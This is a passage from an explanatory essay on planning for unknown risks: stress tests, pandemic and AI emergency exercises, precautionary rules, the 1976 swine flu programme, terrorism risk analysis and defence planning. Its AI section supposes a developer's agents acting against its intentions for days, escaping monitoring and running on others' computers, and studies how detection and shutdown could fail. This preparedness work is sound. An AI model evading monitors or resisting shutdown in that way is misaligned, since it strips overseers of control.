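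The syndicate could also fail without a storm. A court might rule that its policies cover a loss it thought it had excluded, as the UK Supreme Court did after the Covid-19 closures. If its reinsurers' contracts clearly exclude the same loss, the syndicate would have to pay those claims itself.

A reverse test can turn up scenarios that nobody listed because it starts from the ways an organization can fail. Many different events can ruin an insurer, but only in a fairly small number of ways, such as reinsurers not paying, investments collapsing or policies covering more than expected. A manager can start with unpaid reinsurance without first thinking of the particular disaster behind it.

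A reverse stress test still depends on people who understand the organization and are willing to find its weaknesses. Managers who are unwilling can name an extreme event, such as an asteroid strike, and look no further. Like an ordinary stress test, a reverse test cannot rank the scenarios it produces.

### Pandemic exercises and what happened afterwards

Government exercises test plans and people more than financial reserves. In October 2016, more than 900 people from British ministries, the health service and local emergency teams took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic. They concluded that the country's plans and resources could not cope with such a pandemic. One problem was that social care services would struggle to look after the patients hospitals needed to discharge.

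Exercise Cygnus led to 22 recommendations, and the government had completed only eight of them when Covid-19 arrived. The government did not publish the report until October 2020, after a newspaper had leaked it.

Officials had even rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak in February 2016, when Exercise Alice simulated cases of MERS in England. Participants asked for more work on quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment, but the exercise had little effect on the national influenza plan.

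The American equivalent, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and involved federal agencies, 12 states and dozens of hospitals. In its scenario, an influenza virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. Participants found that agencies did not know who was in charge and that the country could not make enough protective equipment and medicine. The health department drafted its report in October 2019, only about three months before the first American case of Covid-19. Hospitals soon ran short of masks, and in March 2020 the White House moved leadership of the response from the health department to the emergency agency, FEMA.

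These exercises identified many of the problems that later occurred, even though they simulated a different virus. That supports the argument that preparing for one event helps with others. But the recommendations, such as hiring more care-home staff, came without funding and had to compete with other priorities for money and attention.

The Covid-19 Inquiry therefore asked for a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with findings published within three months and an action plan within six. The government ran Exercise Pegasus between September and November 2025, its first on this scale since Cygnus. Pegasus simulated an enterovirus pandemic, with separate stages for the disease's emergence, attempts to contain it and its spread across the country. Cygnus had started in the seventh week of its imaginary pandemic, too late to practise containment. A year after Pegasus, the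 House of Lords committee on national risks was still asking for measurable objectives, without which outsiders can hardly tell whether an exercise has changed anything.

### Rehearsing an AI emergency

AI exercises are newer and mostly much smaller. The American cybersecurity agency CISA held two in 2024 and used them to write a guide to sharing information about security incidents that involve AI. In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tested a draft of the guide, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*.

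In January 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought together public safety officials, federal agencies and AI experts to consider how AI could disrupt the emergency services, as described in its *Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* (2025). Its director concluded that "the threat from AI is outpacing our preparedness", as quoted in the group's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response*. The group already favoured stronger AI regulation, so this conclusion is weaker evidence than a list of specific failures would have been.

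*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior government officials played cabinet ministers in a simulated crisis involving AI. The organizers used a method called "the Day After", in which participants typically deal with a future crisis and then return to the present to discuss what they should have done beforehand. This has some of the advantages of a reverse stress test, because people who have just run out of options are likely to notice what other options they needed.

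The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation of a possible loss of control at an AI developer. Participants played American government departments and had to respond while the intelligence was ambiguous and there were signs of foreign interference. An AI emergency could easily begin this way, because it might not be visible like a flood, and officials might spend the first days arguing about whether it was happening.

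Gruetzemacher (2026) found that very little work covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control, and proposed a framework for containing such a system and making infrastructure more resilient. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) made recommendations to both governments and developers, including stronger safety cultures.

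According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been practising for a public and political backlash after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that disables something like banking or the internet. Curi's *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (2026) broke the story in October. A company has good reasons to prepare for a backlash, but these rehearsals do not test whether its staff could stop the attack.

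Financial stress tests may soon cover AI as well. Rees (2026), in *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*, reported that the Bank was considering such a test. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and wants it to require the same for the most severe AI risks. If every insurer had to price the same AI disaster, regulators would learn, as the PRA did with ransomware, how much of the loss the industry had covered and how far insurers disagreed, though not how likely the disaster is.

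Anyone running a reverse stress test of an AI developer would first have to define failure. For an insurer, running out of capital is a good definition because its customers then go unpaid. An AI developer could stay in business after its systems had done enormous harm to other people, so a test that started from bankruptcy would miss some of the worst outcomes. A better test would start from a failure such as the company's AI agents acting against its intentions for days without anyone stopping them.

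The testers would then ask how that could have happened. Perhaps the monitoring system missed the agents, or it raised an alert that nobody read. Perhaps engineers understood the problem but had no authority to shut down a product, or managers delayed because hospitals were using it. If some agents were running on another company's computers, the developer would need to know whom to call and whether that company would act on its report. If the engineers relied on the same AI model for their own work, they would have to respond without it.

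Testers can measure some of the answers. Suppose they judge that the harm becomes irreversible after 48 hours. In a rehearsal, staff take 30 hours to notice the problem, 8 to understand it, 20 to get a decision and 2 to carry out the shutdown. The total is 60 hours, which is too long. If the developer named someone in advance who could order a shutdown at any hour, and this cut the decision to 4 hours, the total would fall to 44. The developer could make this change without knowing how likely the emergency is, but it would have to rehearse again to find out whether that person would really give the order.

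## Precautionary rules: acting when the probability is unknown

Stress tests don't determine which disasters are worth preventing. When nobody can estimate the probabilities, governments sometimes turn to the precautionary principle, often summed up as "better safe than sorry". The idea entered German environmental policy in the 1970s, and the European Union later wrote it into its treaty. Supporters often point to asbestos. Regulators waited for proof that it caused lung disease, which came too late to prevent much of the harm.

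At least four different rules share the name.

| Rule | What triggers it | What it then requires |
|---|---|---|
| No excuse for inaction | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Stop using lack of certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Burden of proof | An activity that threatens health or the environment | The proposer must show that the activity is safe |
| Maximin | Known possible outcomes with unknown probabilities | Choose the option with the best worst case |
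| No risk of ruin | A possible harm that is both global and irreversible | Do not act without near-certainty that the action is safe |

### What each rule demands

Governments adopted the mildest version, "no excuse for inaction", at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. It rules out scientific uncertainty as a sufficient reason for doing nothing, but it doesn't specify what to do. A minister could follow it and still do nothing, on the grounds that every available measure costs too much. Critics call it trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* replies that people have often argued against regulation by citing a lack of proof, even when there was already some evidence of harm.

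The burden-of-proof rule is more demanding. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists endorsed it at a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. Medicines regulators already apply a similar rule by requiring companies to test a drug before selling it. The rule gives companies a reason to study their products, which they may prefer not to do if they can sell anything not yet proved dangerous.

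It is hard to decide how much proof of safety to demand. To be 95% confident that a side effect is rarer than 1 in 100,000, a company would have to test about 300,000 people and find no cases. A regulator who insisted on this for every drug would approve very few.

Maximin, short for "maximize the minimum", is a rule from decision theory. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes an illustration by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the probabilities, B looks sensible because its worst outcome is much better than A's.

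But maximin can also be absurdly cautious. Suppose one policy scores 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another scores 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first policy, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

Maximin can also lead to reckless decisions, because it ignores any reduction in the probability of a disaster. Some chance of a flood remains however high Dutch engineers build a dike, so the worst case after raising it is a flood plus the building costs, which is worse than a flood alone. A planner who followed maximin strictly would therefore leave the dike as it was.

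Gardiner limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions, three of which he took from the philosopher John Rawls:

- decision-makers have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities
- they care little about any gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees
- the other options have outcomes they could not accept
- the threats are realistic

Scenario D, the £300bn disaster, does not qualify because the measure against it removes only a tenth of the expected loss and so guarantees nothing. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the conditions select easy cases, since almost any rule would recommend a cheap precaution that is certain to prevent a catastrophe.

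In harder cases, two rules that both sound precautionary can disagree. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding a chemical might save it, but the lake might also recover without help or die anyway. The chemical would harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm from the chemical as −5, the worst case is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so someone using maximin would leave the lake alone. Another rule, minimax regret, minimizes how much worse a choice could turn out than the best choice in hindsight. That shortfall could be as large as 7 points for doing nothing but only 5 for adding the chemical, so someone using this rule would add it. Each rule has defenders who consider it the right form of precaution.

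### Never accepting a risk of ruin

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) reserves precaution for risks of ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and cannot be undone, with human extinction as the extreme example. It recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis for smaller or local harms.

One argument for precautionary rules is that small risks of ruin add up. Someone who takes a 1-in-10,000 risk once will almost certainly survive, but the same reasoning would justify taking it again. The chance of ruin is about 10% after 1,000 such risks, 63% after 10,000 and over 99% after 50,000. A gambler who goes broke cannot keep betting to win back the loss.

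This is a good argument against accepting such risks indefinitely, but a weaker one against accepting a single risk. If a society took a 1-in-10,000 risk and halved the danger each time it took another, the total risk would never exceed 1 in 5,000. Taleb and colleagues also treat ruin as infinitely bad, so that any chance of it outweighs any benefit. This has the same problem as Weitzman's dismal theorem, and if both acting and not acting carry some chance of ruin, the calculation gives no way to choose between them.

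The rule's results also depend heavily on who decides which harms can spread. Taleb and colleagues exempt small amounts of nuclear power, because its accidents are local, but want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and reach almost everyone's diet. They dismiss the argument that such crops could reduce hunger, which they blame mainly on bad economic and agricultural policies. Someone who thought a famine could spread through the world's food system might use the same rule to argue against limiting the crops.

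### When caution is dangerous too

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that a strong precautionary rule "leads in no direction at all". Approving a drug may expose patients to side effects, but delaying it may let patients die of the disease, so a rule that forbids any choice with a possible risk forbids both. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice only some of the dangers. They fear new technologies more than familiar hazards, and they mind losing something they have more than missing a benefit they never received.

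Defenders of the precautionary principle reply that Sunstein attacked a version few people hold. Most precautionary rules apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Sunstein himself later defended a narrower rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), under which it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. He gave three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians delay when the burdens come now and the benefits much later, and sometimes there are no probabilities to use.

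In 2024 Sunstein warned that even this narrower approach is harder to defend if removing the worst case is very costly, sacrifices large benefits or creates unknown dangers of its own. He suggests first checking whether the decision depends on the probability. If a regulation costs $100m and its benefits lie somewhere between $150m and $5bn, the government should go ahead, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This check doesn't help when the possible benefits range from nothing to preventing extinction.

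Limiting the rule to catastrophes doesn't fully answer Sunstein's original objection. Suppose a government is considering spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Unchecked warming could be catastrophic, but so could a failure of the monsoon rains caused by the spraying. A minimum standard of evidence won't necessarily settle whether to spray, because both dangers may meet it.

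Steel's answer is proportionality, which he breaks into two tests. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest of the precautions that pass. *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015* (Boyer, 2019) gives one of Steel's preferred wordings of the rule, which is that society should phase out or greatly restrict an activity if a scientifically plausible mechanism could make it lead to catastrophe. Under that wording, the government should restrict both the emissions and the spraying, so the rule cannot justify the spraying. But it can justify a carbon tax. Steel cites estimates that an effective one would reduce world output by 1–3.5% by 2050, and sees little reason to think this would be an economic catastrophe.

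If no precaution passes, Steel would raise the standard of evidence until the rule is consistent. This improves on "better safe than sorry", but it cannot settle every case. When the evidence for two catastrophes is equally good and every response risks one of them, planners still have to compare the probabilities and losses, however roughly.

Reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Manson objected that Steel never clearly defines "catastrophe", although the definition determines whether a precaution's cost counts against it. An official who calls a recession a catastrophe could use the consistency test to block the carbon tax.

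Steel also defends precaution on historical grounds: he finds many long, damaging delays in dealing with environmental dangers, but few cases in which governments rushed into seriously harmful regulation. However, one of the best-known overreactions outside environmental policy is a vaccination campaign.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early February 1976, New Jersey's health department sent the CDC virus samples from army recruits who had fallen ill at Fort Dix. Some contained a swine influenza virus similar to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested it had spread among more than 200 recruits. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* describes the illness as mild apart from one or two deaths. Investigators found no contact with pigs and no swine flu cases in nearby towns.

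The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. According to Sencer and Millar's *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), the advisers noted that people under 50 had no antibodies to the virus and that influenza vaccines had a good safety record. For once, there was also time to make a vaccine before the next influenza season. But manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilized eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have stopped production for months. The advisers recommended vaccinating the population, though one member wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead.

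The CDC's director then proposed that the government buy enough vaccine for everyone. A memo to the health secretary argued that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford consulted scientists including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines, and announced the programme with both men beside him. Congress approved it at an estimated cost of $137m.

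In 1976, manufacturers refused to release the swine flu vaccine until the US government agreed to cover claims for side effects, which made many people suspect that something was wrong with it. Vaccination began in the autumn and reached 45 million people, about a fifth of the population, in ten weeks. Doctors then reported more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. The CDC has since put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 extra cases. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. No pandemic occurred, and the new health secretary dismissed the CDC's director.

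The precautionary rules would have led officials to different decisions. Under maximin, they would have vaccinated, since a severe pandemic was far worse than an unnecessary vaccine. A strict burden-of-proof rule would have blocked vaccination, because a trial would have needed hundreds of thousands of people to detect such a rare side effect. Taleb and colleagues exclude vaccination from their rule because its side effects do not spread from person to person.

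A rough calculation supports the decision to prepare. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* puts the American death toll of the 1918 pandemic at 546,000. Suppose a new pandemic would have killed 100,000 people, and vaccinating everyone would have saved half of them. Vaccinating all 215 million Americans would have caused about 2,150 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome and, if one in 20 were fatal, about 110 deaths. On these assumptions, the programme would on average have prevented more deaths than it caused if the chance of a pandemic was above about 0.2%. With a chance of 2%, it would have saved 1,000 lives on average, at $137,000 each.

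In March, a 2% chance of a pandemic was a reasonable guess, because a new virus had spread between people and the last two pandemics had come only 11 years apart. By October, eight months had passed without another outbreak like the one at Fort Dix. That made a pandemic less likely, but the plan had not changed.

Stockpiling the vaccine would have kept most of the protection without exposing anyone to side effects, but officials feared that the virus would spread faster than they could vaccinate. Their fear was reasonable, because at the pace they achieved, 4.5 million people a week, it would have taken about 48 weeks to reach everyone. A real pandemic would probably have sped up vaccination, but perhaps not enough.

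Officials were therefore right to order the vaccine and unlucky that the side effect was too rare for their trials to find. Their decision to start injecting healthy people in October was weaker, because they did not first ask whether the reason for doing so still held. Sencer and Millar acknowledge that making the programme a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop, but they still conclude that it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. Neither is neutral, since Sencer was the dismissed CDC director and Millar had run the programme.

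### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, the CIA's director briefed Vice President Dick Cheney on two Pakistani nuclear scientists. The South China Morning Post's *The One Percent Doctrine* reports that they had met Osama bin Laden three weeks before the September 11 attacks. A Libyan informant had told the CIA that a group co-founded by one of the scientists had asked Libya if it wanted help building nuclear weapons, according to the London Review of Books' *Worst-Case Scenarios*.

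The journalist Ron Suskind wrote that Cheney responded with a new rule that if there was even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb, the government should respond as though it were certain. Suskind called this the one percent doctrine. Paulos (2006), in *Who's Counting*, quotes Suskind's broader version, which covers a 1% chance of anything "unimaginable".

These invented figures show what the broader version does to a ranking of threats.

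| Threat | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Expected deaths under the doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a chemical plant | 10% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Engineered virus | 0.9% | 200,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Series of bombings | 60% | 2,500 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Nuclear bomb | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The nuclear bomb moves from last place to first. The virus drops from second to last, although it is almost as likely as the bomb and would kill twice as many people. If an analyst raised the virus's probability from 0.9% to 1%, the deaths counted for it would jump from 1,800 to 200,000. Above 1%, further intelligence makes no difference, because a threat with a 1% chance is treated the same as one with a 90% chance. Suskind reports that Cheney accepted this and said the issue was "not about our analysis".

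If a nuclear attack would cost $1trn, eliminating a 1% chance of it is worth up to $10bn, which would pay for many investigators and guards. The doctrine of treating the attack as certain raises that limit to $1trn. Cheap precautions are worth taking either way, so the doctrine matters only for very expensive or dangerous responses, such as a war, where a mistake does the most damage.

A war can also cause catastrophes. If an invasion had a 1% chance of leading someone to hand nuclear material to terrorists, an official who followed the doctrine would have to treat that outcome as certain too. Sunstein described this contradiction, and Steel uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq to illustrate his consistency test. Precaution cannot justify a war if every version of the rule that recommends the war also forbids it. Boyer points out that Steel's historical evidence for precaution concerns health and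 the environment, so it lends little support to applying the principle to war.

Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) observes that the Bush administration did not, in practice, treat every 1% threat as a certainty. No government could, because it would run out of money and soldiers. Leaders still had to choose among the threats, and the doctrine gave them no way to do it.

### What a usable rule must state

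The economist Alan Randall proposed a template, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for deciding when to take precautions. Under this template, society should use a remedy stronger than *R* when the evidence that an activity poses a threat worse than *T* exceeds *E*. Planners have to define *R*, *T* and *E* before an emergency, and also decide when the remedy will stop.

A precautionary rule needs to define the harm it covers with a number or a clear description. The word "catastrophe" alone leaves too much to the judgment of whoever is in charge at the time. A rule for influenza might cover any new virus that officials expect to kill more than 50,000 people.

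The minimum evidence should be something people can observe, because the rule is meant for cases where nobody can calculate the probability. Hopster notes that philosophers broadly agree a threat must be a realistic possibility. Officials need a more specific test, such as laboratory proof that a virus has spread between people who had no contact with animals. OpenAI has used a very low standard, adding safeguards because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. That standard is reasonable for a cheap safeguard but would be a poor basis for an expensive or irreversible step, because dangers are so hard to rule out.

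The response should grow with the evidence. After one outbreak, the government might order vaccine and look for more cases. After a second outbreak elsewhere, it might start vaccinating. Planners should check each step against their own rule, in case the response could cause a harm as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. Randall also favours remedies that produce new evidence. The 1976 programme included one, a system for monitoring side effects, which detected the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

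Finally, the rule needs a date or a finding that ends the response. Taleb and colleagues would lift their restrictions only when safety is nearly certain, and they give little weight to a record of success unless it is very long, so a ban could last for generations. For swine flu, the government could have announced in March that it would keep the vaccine in storage if no second outbreak had occurred by 1 October. Officials could then have done so without asking the president to reverse himself.

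## Planning against opponents: defence scenarios and bioterrorism

Unlike floods and viruses, terrorists and enemy commanders can study a government's defences, wait, and attack whatever is still exposed. A planner who treats the chance of an attack like the chance of a flood may therefore protect the wrong place.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has often estimated terrorism risk with this formula:

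risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss.

### Why a defence can move the attack

A hypothetical city has two likely targets, a port and a stadium. An attack on the port would succeed half the time and kill 1,000 people, for an average of 500 deaths per attempt. An attack on the stadium would succeed 70% of the time and kill 600, for an average of 420. Analysts estimate an 80% chance that the next attempt will be at the port and a 20% chance that it will be at the stadium. The city can spend its whole security budget on the port, which would cut the average there to 100 deaths, or split the money between the two and cut both averages to 300.

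| Defence | Average deaths at port | Average deaths at stadium | Expected deaths, using the 80/20 estimate | Expected deaths if the attacker picks the deadlier target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 420 | 484 | 500 |
| All on the port | 100 | 420 | 164 | 420 |
| Split | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The formula favours the port, because defending it seems to prevent two-thirds of the deaths. But an attacker who notices the new defences will attack the stadium instead, where security hasn't changed. Defending the port then saves only 80 lives per attempt, while splitting the budget between the two sites saves 200.

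Real attackers do not always adapt, because some want a particular target for its symbolism and others know little about the defences. On these figures, spending everything on the port is still the better choice if the chance that the attacker adapts is below about 53%.

An attacker can also choose the moment. Suppose a power station is badly guarded on one day in ten. An attack would succeed 95% of the time on those days and 5% on the others, so the average vulnerability is 14%. An attacker who waits for a badly guarded day has a 95% chance of success. Multiplying average threat by average vulnerability misses this because attacks are more likely when the station is most vulnerable. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, showed that such links between threat and vulnerability can reverse the ranking of two risks.

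Ranking possible attacks by likelihood can itself change the risks. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. He chooses the third, so the attacks that the experts thought most likely never happen. A less confident attacker might copy whichever attack the experts rated most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking come true, even a random one.

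Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, a terrorist can attack city A, with a 30% chance of success, or city B, with a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defenders can either reduce the death toll to 100,000 in one city or to 200,000 in both. Neither option changes the chance of success, which is all this attacker cares about.

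If he learns nothing more, he attacks B, so the defenders should protect B. But suppose he can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. There is a 40% chance that he discovers it would fail, and he then tries A instead. If he can research both cities, he attacks whichever would work, chooses A if both would, and stays at home if neither would. Brown and Cox's figures give these expected deaths:

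| What the attacker can learn | Protect A | Protect B | Protect both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 600,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 612,000 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 450,000 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defenders usually don't know which row they are in. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in its worst row. Protecting both cities results in at most 144,000 expected deaths, while protecting B could result in 342,000. If the attacker learns nothing, though, the cautious choice results in 60,000 extra expected deaths. The method resembles maximin, but it makes more sense here than for floods because an opponent deliberately looks for the defender's worst case.

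Brown and Cox also say the attacker who can research both cities poses the lowest risk, because he sometimes calls off the attack, but this contradicts their own numbers. He attacks less often, but the chance of a successful attack is 72%, compared with 60% when he does no research. They are right that a government may gain by revealing some of its defences, since a discouraged terrorist may give up.

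### How many wars to prepare for

The US Defense Department cannot analyse every war it might fight, so officials choose a few detailed scenarios and test proposed forces against them. *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process* (Mazarr, Best and colleagues, 2019) describes a cycle that often takes 18 to 24 months. The policy office first writes a scenario, which can take up to a year. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, then works out how to fight the war and what forces that would take. After that, the army, navy and other services start detailed simulations.

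Mazarr and colleagues thought this process gave leaders useful information about their forces but was too slow and tended to settle on a single approved version of how each war would unfold. After working so hard to agree, few people want to reopen assumptions such as how much warning the United States would get. Yet those assumptions can greatly change the number of troops required, and an opponent has good reason to make them false. The researchers proposed a small team that would continually write rougher scenarios, so that officials could examine more of them quickly.

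Officials also need a rule for how many wars the forces should be able to fight at once. The best-known version is the "two-war" standard of 1993. Hoffman (2025), in *The Next National Defense Strategy*, traces how later administrations changed it:

| Year | What the forces should be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Defeat two regional opponents at nearly the same time |
| 2001 | Swiftly defeat two opponents, and overthrow the government of one |
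| 2006 | Win two conventional wars, or one conventional war and one irregular campaign |
| 2014 | Defeat one regional opponent, and stop a second from achieving its aims or make it pay too high a price |
| 2018 | Defeat one great power while deterring others from taking advantage |
| 2022 | Much the same as in 2018, with more sophisticated testing of scenarios |

Military forces may have shaped these rules more than the reverse. According to RAND's *Balancing Strategy, Forces, and Resources*, the Clinton administration first planned to win one war while holding off the enemy in another. After criticism from Congress and allies, it promised to win both at once, but it barely changed its planned forces apart from improvements in areas such as transport. Hoffman reports that a commission that Congress set up in 1997 suspected the two-war standard had become "a means of justifying the current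 force structure". The think tank CSBA argues that 1993 may have been the last time the Pentagon produced a new vision of how to prepare.

The current rule comes from the *2026 National Defense Strategy* of the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Defense Department). The strategy puts defending the American homeland first and deterring China second. It addresses the possibility that several opponents might attack at once, the "simultaneity problem", mainly by relying on allies to deal with opponents other than China. Allies in Europe, the Middle East and Korea are to take primary responsibility for their own defence, with "critical but more limited" American support.

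CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* summarizes the strategy as "one war plus burden shifting". The public document gives no numbers of troops, ships or aircraft, so outsiders cannot check whether the planned forces could carry it out. It compares the $26trn combined economy of NATO's non-US members with Russia's $2trn. This is good reason to think Europe could eventually defend itself, but turning economic output into trained soldiers and ammunition takes years.

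The case for preparing for two wars at once depends on whether the first makes the second more likely. Suppose two opponents each have a 5% chance of starting a war in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of both wars is 0.25%, or 1 in 400. If the first war raised the chance of the second to 30%, the chance of both would be 1.5%, six times as high. Under a 1-in-200 standard, planners would prepare for both wars only in the second case.

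Hoffman, a former Pentagon official, doubts that opponents take advantage when the United States is fighting elsewhere. The Soviet Union did not attack Western Europe during the Korean and Vietnam wars, and Russia and China made no major move during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq until Russia seized Crimea in 2014. But the forces that the United States kept in reserve may have helped deter them, in which case this record is not evidence that a country with forces for only one war would be equally safe.

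The think tank AEI's *US Defense Policy and Strategic Guidance for a Multi-Theater Military* objects that a force sized for one war "presumes certainty" about where the next war will be. The United States was at war with Iran within weeks of publishing a strategy built around China. Montgomery wrote in *Simultaneity* that the combat was already testing the strategy's assumptions.

### Building for many scenarios

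Capabilities-based planning assumes that nobody can reliably predict the next war. Planners therefore look for forces that would be useful in many possible wars, and choose among them to stay within a limited budget.

In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), RAND Corporation analyst Paul Davis sets out a method that begins with 15 possible conflicts, including a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian invasion of the Baltic states and an American attack on drug lords in Latin America. The list is mainly meant to help people imagine a wider range of conflicts. Davis then picks out seven difficult tasks that could arise in many of them, such as halting an invading army or destroying mobile missile launchers.

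The next step is to break each task into parts that must all work. To halt an invasion, American forces must deploy, set up command and surveillance, get past the enemy's air defences and attack the advancing troops. Davis suggests a goal of stopping the army within 100 km. An army that meets little resistance can cover 40 to 100 km a day, so the defenders have one to two and a half days. If they need four days to organize their command and surveillance, even the slower army will have covered 160 km. A permanent headquarters might help, though more missiles would not, and it would be useful against an invasion in any region.

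Planners then test each part under different conditions, such as little warning or the loss of a nearby base. Davis, Shaver and Beck (2008) extended the method in *Improving Strategic Planning at the Department of Defense* so that leaders could compare options across scenarios, add political and economic criteria, and change the assumptions and weights.

Versatility has a cost. Suppose one purchase would raise the chance of winning a war over Taiwan from 50% to 80% but would be useless elsewhere. Another, at the same price, would raise the chance of winning any likely war from 50% to 65%. The specialized purchase is better only if the next war is more likely than not to be over Taiwan. (This ignores the possibility that some wars matter far more than others, which is the main argument for concentrating on China.)

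Mazarr and colleagues add that if planners do not have to name an enemy, each service can more easily claim that the equipment it already wants is a vital capability. Naming a specific opponent forces planners to consider real distances, weapons and allies. The study therefore recommends combining the two approaches and checking the result against what the country can afford.

### Finding the conditions under which a plan fails

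Researchers at RAND also developed robust decision making, which uses computers to search for a plan's weaknesses. Analysts simulate how the plan would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without first deciding how likely each one is. They then look for conditions that the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with those conditions and run the simulations again.

Suppose planners want to reinforce an island before an invader can capture it. They simulate 1,000 futures, varying the warning time, the weather, the enemy's missiles and the state of the airfields. The plan fails in 300. In 240 of those failures, the defenders had less than five days' warning and had also lost the main airfield. Only 40 of the successes had both problems. This combination therefore occurs in 80% of the failures, and the plan fails in 86% of the futures that include it. The planners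 could store equipment on the island or prepare a second airfield, and then test whether that helps.

The planners chose the futures to cover a wide range, and a very unlikely future counts as much as a likely one, so the 300 failures do not mean that the plan has a 30% chance of failing. The planners still have to judge whether short warning combined with a lost airfield is plausible enough to spend money on. An opponent could cause both with a surprise missile attack on the airfield, so they should be especially wary of this combination.

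RAND researchers also applied the method to a civilian problem, the long-term plan of a water agency in southern California. The plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground to refill the aquifer. The agency could watch for these changes and delay some expensive projects until it saw them.

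Like a reverse stress test, robust decision making starts from failure, but it can find combinations of conditions that managers would not have thought of. It can only test what the model includes, so if the analysts never vary an ally's loyalty or add a new kind of weapon, the simulations will not reveal that the plan depends on these factors.

### What wargames can and cannot show

In a wargame, people play the opposing sides and respond to each other's decisions. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that nobody, however imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them. An opposing player can think of some of those things.

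The most famous example is Millennium Challenge, a 2002 American military exercise. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the imaginary enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic surveillance, then used missiles and small boats to sink 16 American ships in the simulation. Because thousands of troops were waiting to rehearse later stages, the controllers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next. The restrictions made the rest of the exercise a poor test of how the American plan would fare against a determined opponent.

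A wargame cannot give the probability of winning. Each game follows one series of choices, and different players or rules might lead to a different result. Even an unbroken run of wins is weak evidence if it is short, because a plan with a 30% chance of failing would survive five independent games in a row about one time in six.

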